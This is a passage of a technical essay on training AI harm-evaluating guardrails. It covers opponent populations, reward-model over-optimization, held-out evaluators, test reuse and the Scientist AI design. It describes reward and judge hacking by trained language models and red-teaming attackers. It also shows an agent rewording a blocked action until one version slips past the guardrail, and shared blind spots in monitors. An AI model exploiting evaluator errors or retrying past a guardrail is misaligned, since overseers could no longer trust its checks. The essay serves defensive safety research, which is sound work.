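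Lanctot and colleagues argue that fictitious play ignores how good the saved opponents are, so it can keep generating the same response, and that the double oracle may never prepare a player for situations that don't occur at equilibrium. As a compromise, they favour stronger policies but give every saved policy a probability of at least γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.4 and 11 policies, each one gets at least 3.6 percent of the matches. A similar minimum when training a guardrail would keep an old generator in use even when the evaluator seemed to have mastered its attacks.

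They tested the approach on laser tag, in which two players move through a maze and score by hitting each other with light beams. They trained several pairs of players that differed only in their random seeds, then swapped partners between pairs. The population version was a faster approximation of PSRO that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, here ten. The table gives the two players' combined scores.

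| Map | Independent, same pair | Independent, swapped | Population, same pair | Population, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 28.20 | 26.63 |
| Small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 27.00 | 23.45 |
| Small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 18.72 | 15.90 |

On the last map, independent learners lost 72 percent of their score when paired with an agent they hadn't trained with, while the population version lost 15 percent. The independent learners had overfitted to their training partner. An evaluator trained with a single generator could overfit to that generator in the same way.

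The results for poker were less clear. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, an earlier neural version of fictitious play was harder to exploit than PSRO, but PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO may trade some precision in finding the equilibrium for the ability to adapt to different opponents. A guardrail's evaluator needs above all to be hard to exploit, so this result counts somewhat against PSRO.

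### The hall of fame

Researchers in evolutionary computation met the same problems earlier. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best ones. In competitive coevolution, one population (the hosts) tries to solve a problem, and another (the parasites) tries to defeat the hosts. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) note that this competition automatically generates a large amount of training data and can produce a convenient curriculum without anyone designing it.

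In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed three improvements and tested them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The best known is the hall of fame, which saves good individuals from each generation so that later generations also play against them.

Another of their methods, competitive fitness sharing, protects rare skills. For each parasite it beats, a host earns a reward of 1 divided by the number of hosts that beat that parasite. Suppose 19 of 20 evaluators catch a live-files attack and only the other one catches a permissions attack. The 19 get about 0.05 each, and the other gets 1. If every catch earned the same reward, all 20 would score equally, and the only evaluator that recognized the permissions attack could disappear by chance. The third method, shared sampling, selects a strong and varied set of parasites for testing, so that each host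 does not have to play every parasite.

A hall of fame doesn't always produce the strongest player. In one later experiment, individuals that evolved with it made clearer progress against their own past opponents but lost to individuals that evolved without it. An evaluator's success against every saved generator may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles attacks from a generator with a different history.

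### Testing against earlier opponents

Scores against current opponents cannot show whether two populations are improving, cycling or drifting, because the opponents are changing too. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a test called Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents. At the end of a run, researchers take the best individual from each generation and play it against the best opponents from earlier generations. This lets them hold one side fixed and see how results change as the other evolves.

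The next table applies the idea to the evaluator that forgets half of what it knew about a family each round, and extends the test to later generators. Each entry is the percentage of attacks the evaluator misses.

| Evaluator | Generator 1: live files | Generator 2: links | Generator 3: permissions | Generator 4: live files | Generator 5: links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
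| After round 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| After round 4 | 0 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| After round 5 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 50 | 0 |

During training, engineers would see only each evaluator's results against the generator it has just trained on and against the next generator. The first result is always 0. The second is 100, 100, 75 and then 75, which they could mistake for slow progress.

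The columns show the evaluator's forgetting. Its miss rate against Generator 1 rises from 0 to 50 and then 75 percent. The rate returns to 0 in round 4 only because the generator goes back to live files and the evaluator relearns them. The return to 0 and the identical columns for Generators 1 and 4 are signs of cycling. If the generator had never gone back to live files, the miss rate would have kept rising, to 88 percent in round 4 and 94 percent in round 5. An evaluator that forgot nothing would have a miss rate of 0 against every generator it had trained on so far.

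The test takes little compute compared with training. With 50 saved versions of each model, the full table has 2,500 entries, and at 1,000 hypotheses per entry the evaluators would produce 2.5 million scores. The judge would label only 50,000 hypotheses, because the correct label doesn't depend on which evaluator is being tested. The judge should first update any outdated labels, because they could be mistaken for forgetting.

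### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races with different units. Many strategies beat one another in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so an agent trained against only the latest opponent can keep switching strategies without improving. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tried to avoid this by training a league of 12 agents.

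All 12 began by learning to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During league training, the system regularly saved frozen copies of them, called players, as additional opponents. It had created almost 900 players by the end.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35%), all saved players (50%), and old main agents it can no longer beat or saved main exploiters (15%) | Never |
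| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with practice against earlier versions if it wins too rarely | After every save |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | With 25% probability after a save |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. A league exploiter looks for strategies that no player in the league can beat. The system saves either kind once it wins more than 70 percent of its games against each of its targets, or when it runs out of time. Exploiters don't need to be good all-round players, because they are there to expose weaknesses that the main agents then learn to fix.

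Many games against old players would be wasted, since a main agent already wins nearly all of them. The matchmaking rule therefore gives more games to difficult opponents. If agent A beats player B with probability x, then A meets B with a probability proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games more strongly on the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent beats 899 saved players 99 percent of the time but beats one exploiter only 5 percent of the time. If it met all players equally often, it would face that exploiter in 0.1 percent of its games. The rule raises this to about 10 percent with p = 1 and 91 percent with p = 2.

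The formula gives no games to an opponent that the agent always beats. The agent could then forget how to beat that opponent, so AlphaStar keeps re-estimating win rates with separate test games. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use a different formula, f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength, because an agent that loses every game learns little from the results.

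A guardrail could copy this structure. The evaluator would be the main agent, and some generators would repeatedly restart from scratch to attack its latest version, much as the attackers do in Active Attacks. Others would look for hypotheses that fool every saved evaluator. But in StarCraft the game determines who has won, whereas the guardrail relies on a judge. A generator that exploits the judge's mistakes would therefore look like a very strong exploiter, and the matchmaking rule would send more and more of its hypotheses to the evaluator.

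### What the league added

The three final main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of the human players on StarCraft's official European server. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly. The ablations, which used one map and one race, are more informative about forgetting. The first set trained only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. Elo measures playing strength, and the last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

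| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against the past |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by the matchmaking rule | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half matchmaking rule | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against the latest version alone gave nearly the highest rating, but the agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Training only against earlier versions reduced forgetting but made the agent much weaker. Mixing the two avoided both problems. These runs differed only in their choice of opponents and so probably used similar amounts of compute, which makes them fairly good evidence that old opponents can reduce forgetting without making the agent weaker, at least in this game.

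The benefit of adding specialized exploiters is harder to judge. Relative population performance measures how well a league does against another population when each side uses its best mixture of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

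Vinyals and colleagues limited the number of training steps but don't say whether the limit applied to each agent or to the whole league. If it applied to each agent, the larger leagues used more compute, which could explain some of the gain. The test opponents also included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured leagues that had trained against exploiters. The ablations add each type of exploiter as a whole, so they don't show how much the restarts contributed.

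In the full run, each agent trained on 32 of Google's specialized AI chips for 44 days. The three main agents used a quarter of the total 16,896 chip-days, and the rest went into producing opponents for them.

Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beats the next at least 70 percent of the time, among the saved players of one race. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents' training mostly did not go in circles.

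Training a StarCraft agent may require a population of opponents more than training a harm evaluator does. No single StarCraft strategy beats all the others, whereas a harm evaluator could in principle score every hypothesis correctly. If the evaluator's network is large enough, old opponents are needed only to keep it from forgetting what it has learned. A few saved generators, or perhaps even a well-maintained replay buffer, might then be enough.

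### Language models and the cost of a fair comparison

Some recent red-teaming work also trains several language models instead of one. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that a single attacker cannot easily cover every attack style and type of harm, so it trains several specialized attackers, and it reports attacks that are both more diverse and more effective. CoER applies the idea to co-training by keeping past models as opponents. Game theorists have also become interested in the problem, and *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of PSRO methods, cites a game-theoretic framework for red-teaming language models.

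It remains unclear whether the benefit for language models would hold at equal compute. A fair test should compare five attackers trained for 1,000 steps each with one attacker trained for 5,000 steps, and with one that restarts every 1,000 steps. Otherwise the extra training alone might explain any improvement. The comparison should also count the resources needed to test saved models against each other and label their attacks.

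Splitting a fixed budget among several attackers could help or hurt. Suppose one attacker with the full budget has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular attack family. If five attackers share that budget and each has a 4 percent chance, the chance that at least one finds the family is 18 percent, which is slightly worse. But if a single attacker does most of its exploring early and then collapses, each of the five might still have a 15 percent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 56 percent. These figures assume that the attackers search independently, which is optimistic if they all start from the same model.

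If none of the attackers can find the family, adding more of them leaves the chance at zero. AlphaStar faced the same problem. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them badly, so random exploration is very unlikely to discover a good air strategy. Vinyals and colleagues used human games to get past this. Imitating humans alone gave an Elo rating of 936, reinforcement learning without human data gave 149, and reinforcement learning with all the human data gave 1,540.

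Better exploiters can also find weaknesses that a league would otherwise miss. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a goal to pursue and reports that these exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses. For the guardrail, engineers could similarly assign each generator a different kind of cause, such as faulty backups, hidden links or wrong permissions, and start some generators from incident reports.

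### Redundant members and using several at once

Many saved models are nearly identical to their neighbours. In the laser tag experiment, the loss on the hardest map when partners changed fell from 25 percent with three levels to 16 percent with five, but only to 15 percent with ten.

Redundant members can also leave rare attack families underrepresented in training, as a uniform replay buffer does. Engineers could look for duplicates in the table of evaluators against generators. In the example above, Generators 1 and 4 have identical results against every evaluator, so one of them may be enough. But two generators can have the same miss rate while making different proposals, and a later evaluator might handle one well and the other badly. Engineers should compare the two generators' proposals before deleting either one.

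A StarCraft agent has to commit to one strategy in each game, but a guardrail can run several saved evaluators on the same hypothesis and take the highest harm score. In the three-family game, three evaluators that each guard against a different family would then catch every attack, instead of missing two thirds of them. This takes three times as much computation for each score.

It also raises the number of false alarms. Suppose each evaluator wrongly gives a high score to 2 percent of harmless hypotheses, and their mistakes are independent. With three evaluators, the combined rate is about 6 percent, and with 20 it is 33 percent. Evaluators trained on similar data would share many of their mistakes, so the rate would rise less, but they would also miss more of the same harmful hypotheses.

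Combining generators is less risky. If the guardrail pools their proposals and the evaluator and plausibility calculation stay fixed, adding a generator cannot lower the largest product of plausibility and harm, which the harm bound depends on. An old generator that still proposes the patient-database hypothesis can therefore be worth keeping in the finished guardrail, even if the evaluator no longer learns from it.

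## Optimizing against a fixed evaluator and checking with a held-out one

Instead of using replay buffers and old opponents to protect a changing evaluator, engineers could freeze it. A frozen evaluator can't forget, and the pair can't cycle because only the generator changes. But the evaluator's mistakes also remain, and a generator trained on its scores will drift towards them. The frozen-defender experiment showed that freezing the evaluator doesn't keep the generator's output varied either.

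Engineers can also reserve a separate fixed evaluator for measurement and train neither model on its scores. It has to be separate because a high score from the evaluator the generator trained on may only mean that the generator has found that evaluator's mistakes. Research on reward models shows how much the two evaluators' scores can differ.

### A gold score and a proxy score

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Developers train chatbots on its scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If they train for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the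 "gold" model, took the place of the humans:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers, and the gold model picks the better one in each pair. This gives 100,000 comparisons, of which 10 percent stay out of training.
2. A smaller "proxy" reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trains on these comparisons and then stays fixed.
3. The researchers optimize a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxy's scores.
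4. The gold model scores the resulting answers, but no training uses these scores.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's weights. For both, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using the KL divergence in units called nats. For best-of-n it follows from n alone:

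KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 1,000 answers moves the distribution by 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 moves it by 10. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score's gain over the original model:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it.

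The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the curve's height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score reaches its maximum gain of 1 at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Halving β would double both the peak's height and the value of d at which it occurs.

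The reinforcement learning curve peaks at distance d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near the start. They tested the best-of-n curve more strictly, choosing its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirming it up to n = 60,000.

### What narrows the gap

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

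More data also raised the gold score and narrowed the gap, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. This suggests that a harm evaluator would gain much more from new labelled cases than from further training on the old ones.

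The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

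Random noise in the proxy can explain only part of the gap. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so more optimization would never lower the gold score. The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse away from its training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and give high scores to absurdly long ones.

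### What later studies confirm and revise

The same rise and fall has appeared in many settings since 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a language model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then declined while the proxy score rose to 72 percent.

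*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined which rewards were undeserved. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers but took no part in training. On medical questions, among the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met, the share that all three held-out models rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The training score peaked at or just before the end of every run, so with GPT-4o-mini as judge it did not show that the real improvement had stopped much earlier.

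Training with the stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Models that compared answers without the list still judged the ones from before training to be better. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A held-out evaluator that relied on the same incomplete list would miss this kind of decline.

Four years after Gao and colleagues failed to find a clean law for data, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the gold gain cannot exceed

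σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit from K, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 37 percent. The test of the law covered that range and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, a curve in which peak gains grow with √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, and one in which they grow with ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the two are hard to tell apart. A curve proportional to M explained only 57 percent.

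The law also suggests how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If K grows with ln M, ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats of optimization, or roughly ten times as many candidates in best-of-n. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a language model, so the rule is untested for a trained generator.

Optimizing against a fixed evaluator can make a model worse without first making it better. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics, using frozen language models as judges. None of the 12 pairings gained more than 4 percentage points on held-out problems. In one, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. One accepted solution was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. In a control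 run that rewarded correct answers, the larger model gained 5.4 points but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge was not the only obstacle for the smaller model. Judges that were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions before training were fooled less by the end.

Accuracy on a fixed test is an unreliable guide to which evaluator to train a generator against. A fixed test contains few of the strange outputs that a generator produces later in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saved versions of a judge of short stories during its training. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold model on 79.2 percent of test pairs and the version from step 300 on 82.3 percent, but training against the earlier version produced a better story writer.

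### Retraining the reward model

If developers collect new comparisons after each round and retrain the reward model, it can learn about the answers that exploited it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that the coefficients stay constant and that the total distance d divides equally among k rounds. The final gold score then rises by

β · d · ln k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so later rounds add less and less.

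*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. For most methods, the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained with every method tested. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, which supports keeping a full replay buffer. Restarting the language model from its original weights was also reliable, whereas runs that built on earlier policies often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

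Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, went further and trained an attacker against the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to find suspicious answers:

1. The attacker earns the reward R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ is usually greater than 1. If R₁ is below the average for ordinary answers, a large penalty applies.
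2. A filter keeps answers that the target rates above average and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. About 1,000 of these answers join the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer and labelled as the worse of the two.
4. A new reward model trains from scratch, and the attack starts again.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human reviewers confirmed 79 to 100 percent of the attacks. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

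After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the test with a gold model, the peak score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score declined less afterwards. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that language models trained on hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point and that an LLM judge preferred their answers.

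Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. The method also can't find an error that both reward models make, because the models then agree.

Adv-RM labels an unusual answer as bad if one model rates it highly and the other does not, which would be dangerous for a harm evaluator. A hypothesis that fits this pattern could be a false alarm, such as the ventilator story, but it could also be a real, unfamiliar danger that only the first evaluator detects. Training would then make that evaluator miss it. Engineers could still use disagreement to find cases worth checking, but a judge should label them. To look for misses, they would also have to reverse the reward and search for hypotheses that the first evaluator scores low and the second scores high.

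### Two kinds of pressure on a guardrail

The guardrail's search resembles best-of-n, and it favours hypotheses whose harm the evaluator overrates. This makes the guardrail too cautious but doesn't necessarily break the harm bound. With enough data, the proof of the bound also applies to the evaluator's scores, so the reported score is still high enough for the bound to hold unless the evaluator underrates the true hypothesis's harm.

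An agent that rewrites a blocked action until a version passes selects for errors in the opposite direction, harm scores that are too low. Suppose each harmful version has a 1 percent chance of getting past the guardrail, independently of the others. An agent that tries 100 versions then has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Engineers should therefore limit retries as well as measure the miss rate.

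### What to keep out of training

No gold model exists for harm under a hypothesis, so engineers would need a substitute, which they could build by combining three kinds of held-out test.

| Kept out of training | When to use it | What it measures | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attack families | After each round | Whether the evaluator handles dangers unlike those it trained on | Examples of the family in the replay buffer |
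| A second evaluator built from different data | Every few rounds | Whether the training scores are drifting away from an outside estimate | Shared data or labels |
| A sealed set of labelled cases | Once, before deployment | The miss rate for a stated kind of case | Any earlier decision based on its results |

To withhold a family of hypotheses, such as those about file permissions, engineers have to remove it from the starting data and the buffer. The generator may still produce hypotheses about permissions during training, so a filter should send them to the test set instead of the evaluator's next batch. Families should differ in the cause of the harm, because a reworded version of a known danger is too easy a test.

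Engineers can also rotate the withheld family. With five families, they would train five evaluators, each without one of them. If the miss rates on the withheld families are 2, 3, 2, 4 and 60 percent, the average of 14 percent hides the 60 percent miss rate on the last family. Tests against past opponents can't replace this check, because the evaluator has already trained on those opponents' attacks. But the deployed evaluator would normally train on all five families, so the results measure how well the training method generalizes, not how well the deployed evaluator itself performs.

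### Why a second evaluator can share the same blind spots

If two evaluators each miss 2 percent of dangerous hypotheses and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same hypothesis 0.04 percent of the time. If half of each evaluator's misses come from the same gap in their training data, this will happen about 1 percent of the time, or 25 times as often. Comparing their scores wouldn't reveal these shared misses, since both scores would be low. Engineers can measure the overlap only on cases with trusted labels.

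Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers that match their own. Some judges also inflated the results of models from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Using a second evaluator from another company may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and even between two types of judge. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions of each kind.

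Raychev and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to keep a gold score independent. Their gold model supplied the labels for the smaller judges, and all the models came from one family, Qwen3. Tests of the gold model, the judges and the story writers also reused the same 1,000 records. The gold model rated stories from writers trained with verdict-only judges clearly higher than stories from writers trained with judges that reason first. Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different judge, which chose the verdict-only group's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. That judge was also a Qwen3 model, so even a clear result would have been weak confirmation.

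For the hospital guardrail, a more independent evaluator would start from a different base model and learn from trials on copied servers and incidents at other hospitals. It should not learn from the training judge's labels, because it would then inherit that judge's mistakes.

### What 300 cases without a miss can show

The sealed set should contain dangerous hypotheses with trusted labels, because harmless ones say nothing about misses. If the evaluator's true miss rate is p, it gets through 300 independent cases without a miss with probability

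(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The probability of seeing no misses in 300 cases is 0.05 when the miss rate p is 0.00994, so 0 misses in 300 cases puts the miss rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The cases have to be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 hypotheses in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the evaluator, they count as only 30 cases and the limit is 9.5 percent. The limit for a single family is also 9.5 percent if the set contains ten families with 30 cases each.

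The result also applies only to the distribution the cases came from. If one in 1,000 hypotheses in that distribution concerns a link to a patient database, a set of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing none. The evaluator could then miss every such hypothesis and still pass. A generator that searches for hypotheses the evaluator misses also changes the distribution, and could make an error that is rare in the test very common.

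### How repeated use wears out a test

The gold score is useful for deciding when to stop training, since the training score keeps rising. But each decision based on a held-out test makes the test less independent. If 20 saved evaluators each miss 1 percent of dangerous hypotheses, with errors on different cases, each has a 4.9 percent chance of passing a test of 300 dangerous hypotheses without a miss. The chance that at least one passes is 63 percent, and engineers who choose that one will wrongly think it is better than the rest.

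Feedback makes this worse, because engineers change the next evaluator in response to the last result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that reusing a held-out set this way can easily lead to overfitting to that set. One of its remedies is to restrict how much information the results reveal. If engineers learn only "pass" or "fail", 20 rounds can lead to any of about a million different evaluators, and the test has to be large enough to allow for all of them. The table shows how many cases an evaluator would then have to judge without a miss to support the same 1 percent limit at 95 percent confidence.

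| Use of the test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One evaluator, tested once | 300 |
| The best of 20 evaluators, all trained before the test | 600 |
| 20 rounds of pass-or-fail results, with changes between rounds | 1,700 |

Measuring the error rate itself takes far more cases. Estimating it to within one percentage point for 20 models takes about 33,000 cases, even if no result influences a later model, according to a formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). Using a fresh set of cases for each model would take 20 times as many.

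The 2015 paper also describes a reusable holdout, a procedure that controls access to the test set so that analysts can check many ideas without overfitting to it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad ideas this procedure can handle grows only with the square of the test set's size, a limit that an automated search could exceed.

Engineers can avoid using up the held-out set by using a different signal to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely a language model was to write the same answers with and without the list of criteria in its prompt. In all four runs, the two likelihoods were closest within 100 training steps of the best reference score, and the comparison needed no outside judge. It is unknown whether a similar comparison would work for a hypothesis generator.

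Engineers should not open the sealed set until they have chosen the evaluator, its threshold and the rule for passing. If the evaluator fails and they use the cases it missed to repair it, those cases become training data, and the repaired version needs a new sealed set.

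## The Scientist AI design: an evaluator whose target does not depend on the generator

An evaluator that trains on a generator's latest output can forget what it knew, but freezing it preserves its mistakes. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montréal in June 2025, is working on a system called the Scientist AI, whose evaluator keeps learning while the correct answers it is trained to give stay fixed throughout a training run. Its two main parts are an "Explainer", which proposes statements about the world, and a "Predictor", which estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The Predictor also serves as the guardrail, so one model estimates both plausibility and harm.

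### How the two models answer a question

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues write the Predictor as Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that statement y is true in context x. The correct value is the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world and D_n is a fixed dataset of n observations.

Before training, a step called contextualization separates facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts, and almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said. If a technician writes in an email that nobody uses the hospital folder, the dataset records only that the technician wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This is meant to let the Predictor explain what people write without imitating them, because imitation could also teach it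 their goals.

The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the Explainer's help. Suppose its direct estimate of the harm from deleting the folder is 0.01. The Explainer then proposes the statement "a live system still uses some of the files". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.09, and puts the probability of harm at 0.5 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. The system averages the two cases:

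0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91 × 0.01 ≈ 0.054

The guardrail blocks an action if, compared with doing nothing, it raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If p is 0.001 without the deletion, an estimate of 0.01 with it raises the log-odds by 2.3, and an estimate of 0.054 raises them by 4.0. With a threshold of 3, about a twentyfold rise in the odds, the guardrail blocks the deletion only if the Explainer has proposed the live-files statement.

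The 2024 guardrail would report 0.5 here, because it uses the harm probability under a single cautious hypothesis. An average gives unlikely dangers less weight, so the new guardrail needs a lower threshold to be equally careful.

### What the paper says about training

The Predictor's loss, J(Q), must be zero when Q equals P_n and positive for every other Q. It is a weighted average of losses on individual queries, and queries about harm must receive at least a set share of the weight. Bengio and colleagues do not give a formula for the loss on a single query.

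The Explainer's proposals enter the Predictor's training. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the proposed statements, and gradients flow through those assignments. This is how it learns about things nobody has observed directly, such as whether the technician was right. But the proposals don't change the target, because the correct probability of a statement depends only on the prior and the data, however often the Explainer proposes it.

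The paper gives much less detail about how the Explainer learns. It describes a trained model that proposes relevant statements, but does not specify the model's loss or how its updates alternate with the Predictor's. It is therefore unclear whether the Explainer's reward depends on the Predictor's scores, as the generator's reward does in the co-training loop.

In the theory, the loss J depends only on the Predictor, but engineers would have to estimate it from a small set of statements chosen by a changing Explainer. Bengio and colleagues do not show that this estimate is still minimized at P_n. In EB-GFN, a biased sampler could push a correct energy function away from the right answer even though the data stayed fixed.

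### Why a fixed target prevents cycling

If J is fixed and training follows its gradient in very small steps, then

dJ/dt = −‖∇J‖²

J therefore falls whenever the Predictor changes. The Predictor cannot return to an earlier state, because J would have to rise to its earlier value. This argument does not apply to the Dirac-GAN's discriminator, because its loss changes whenever the generator moves.

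The argument is weaker if the Explainer influences how much weight each query gets. The loss then keeps changing, although every version still has a minimum at P_n. If each version is convex in the Predictor's parameters, a small training step cannot increase the distance to P_n. Neural network losses are not convex, however, so training on one set of statements can undo what the network learned from another.

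A small network may also be unable to represent P_n. It can then only approximate P_n, and the best approximation depends on which statements the Explainer proposes most often, so the effective target still changes when the Explainer's proposals change. A fixed target removes the main cause of cycling in GANs, but forgetting and limited capacity could still cause cycling.

### Consequence invariance

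LawZero's other main requirement for training is consequence invariance, which means that the loss, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause in the outside world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game. A Predictor rewarded for how its published forecasts turned out could similarly learn to make them come true.

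The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. During training it evaluates questions such as "what would happen if you answered 0.3?", but the predicted result provides no training signal. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately remains an open problem.

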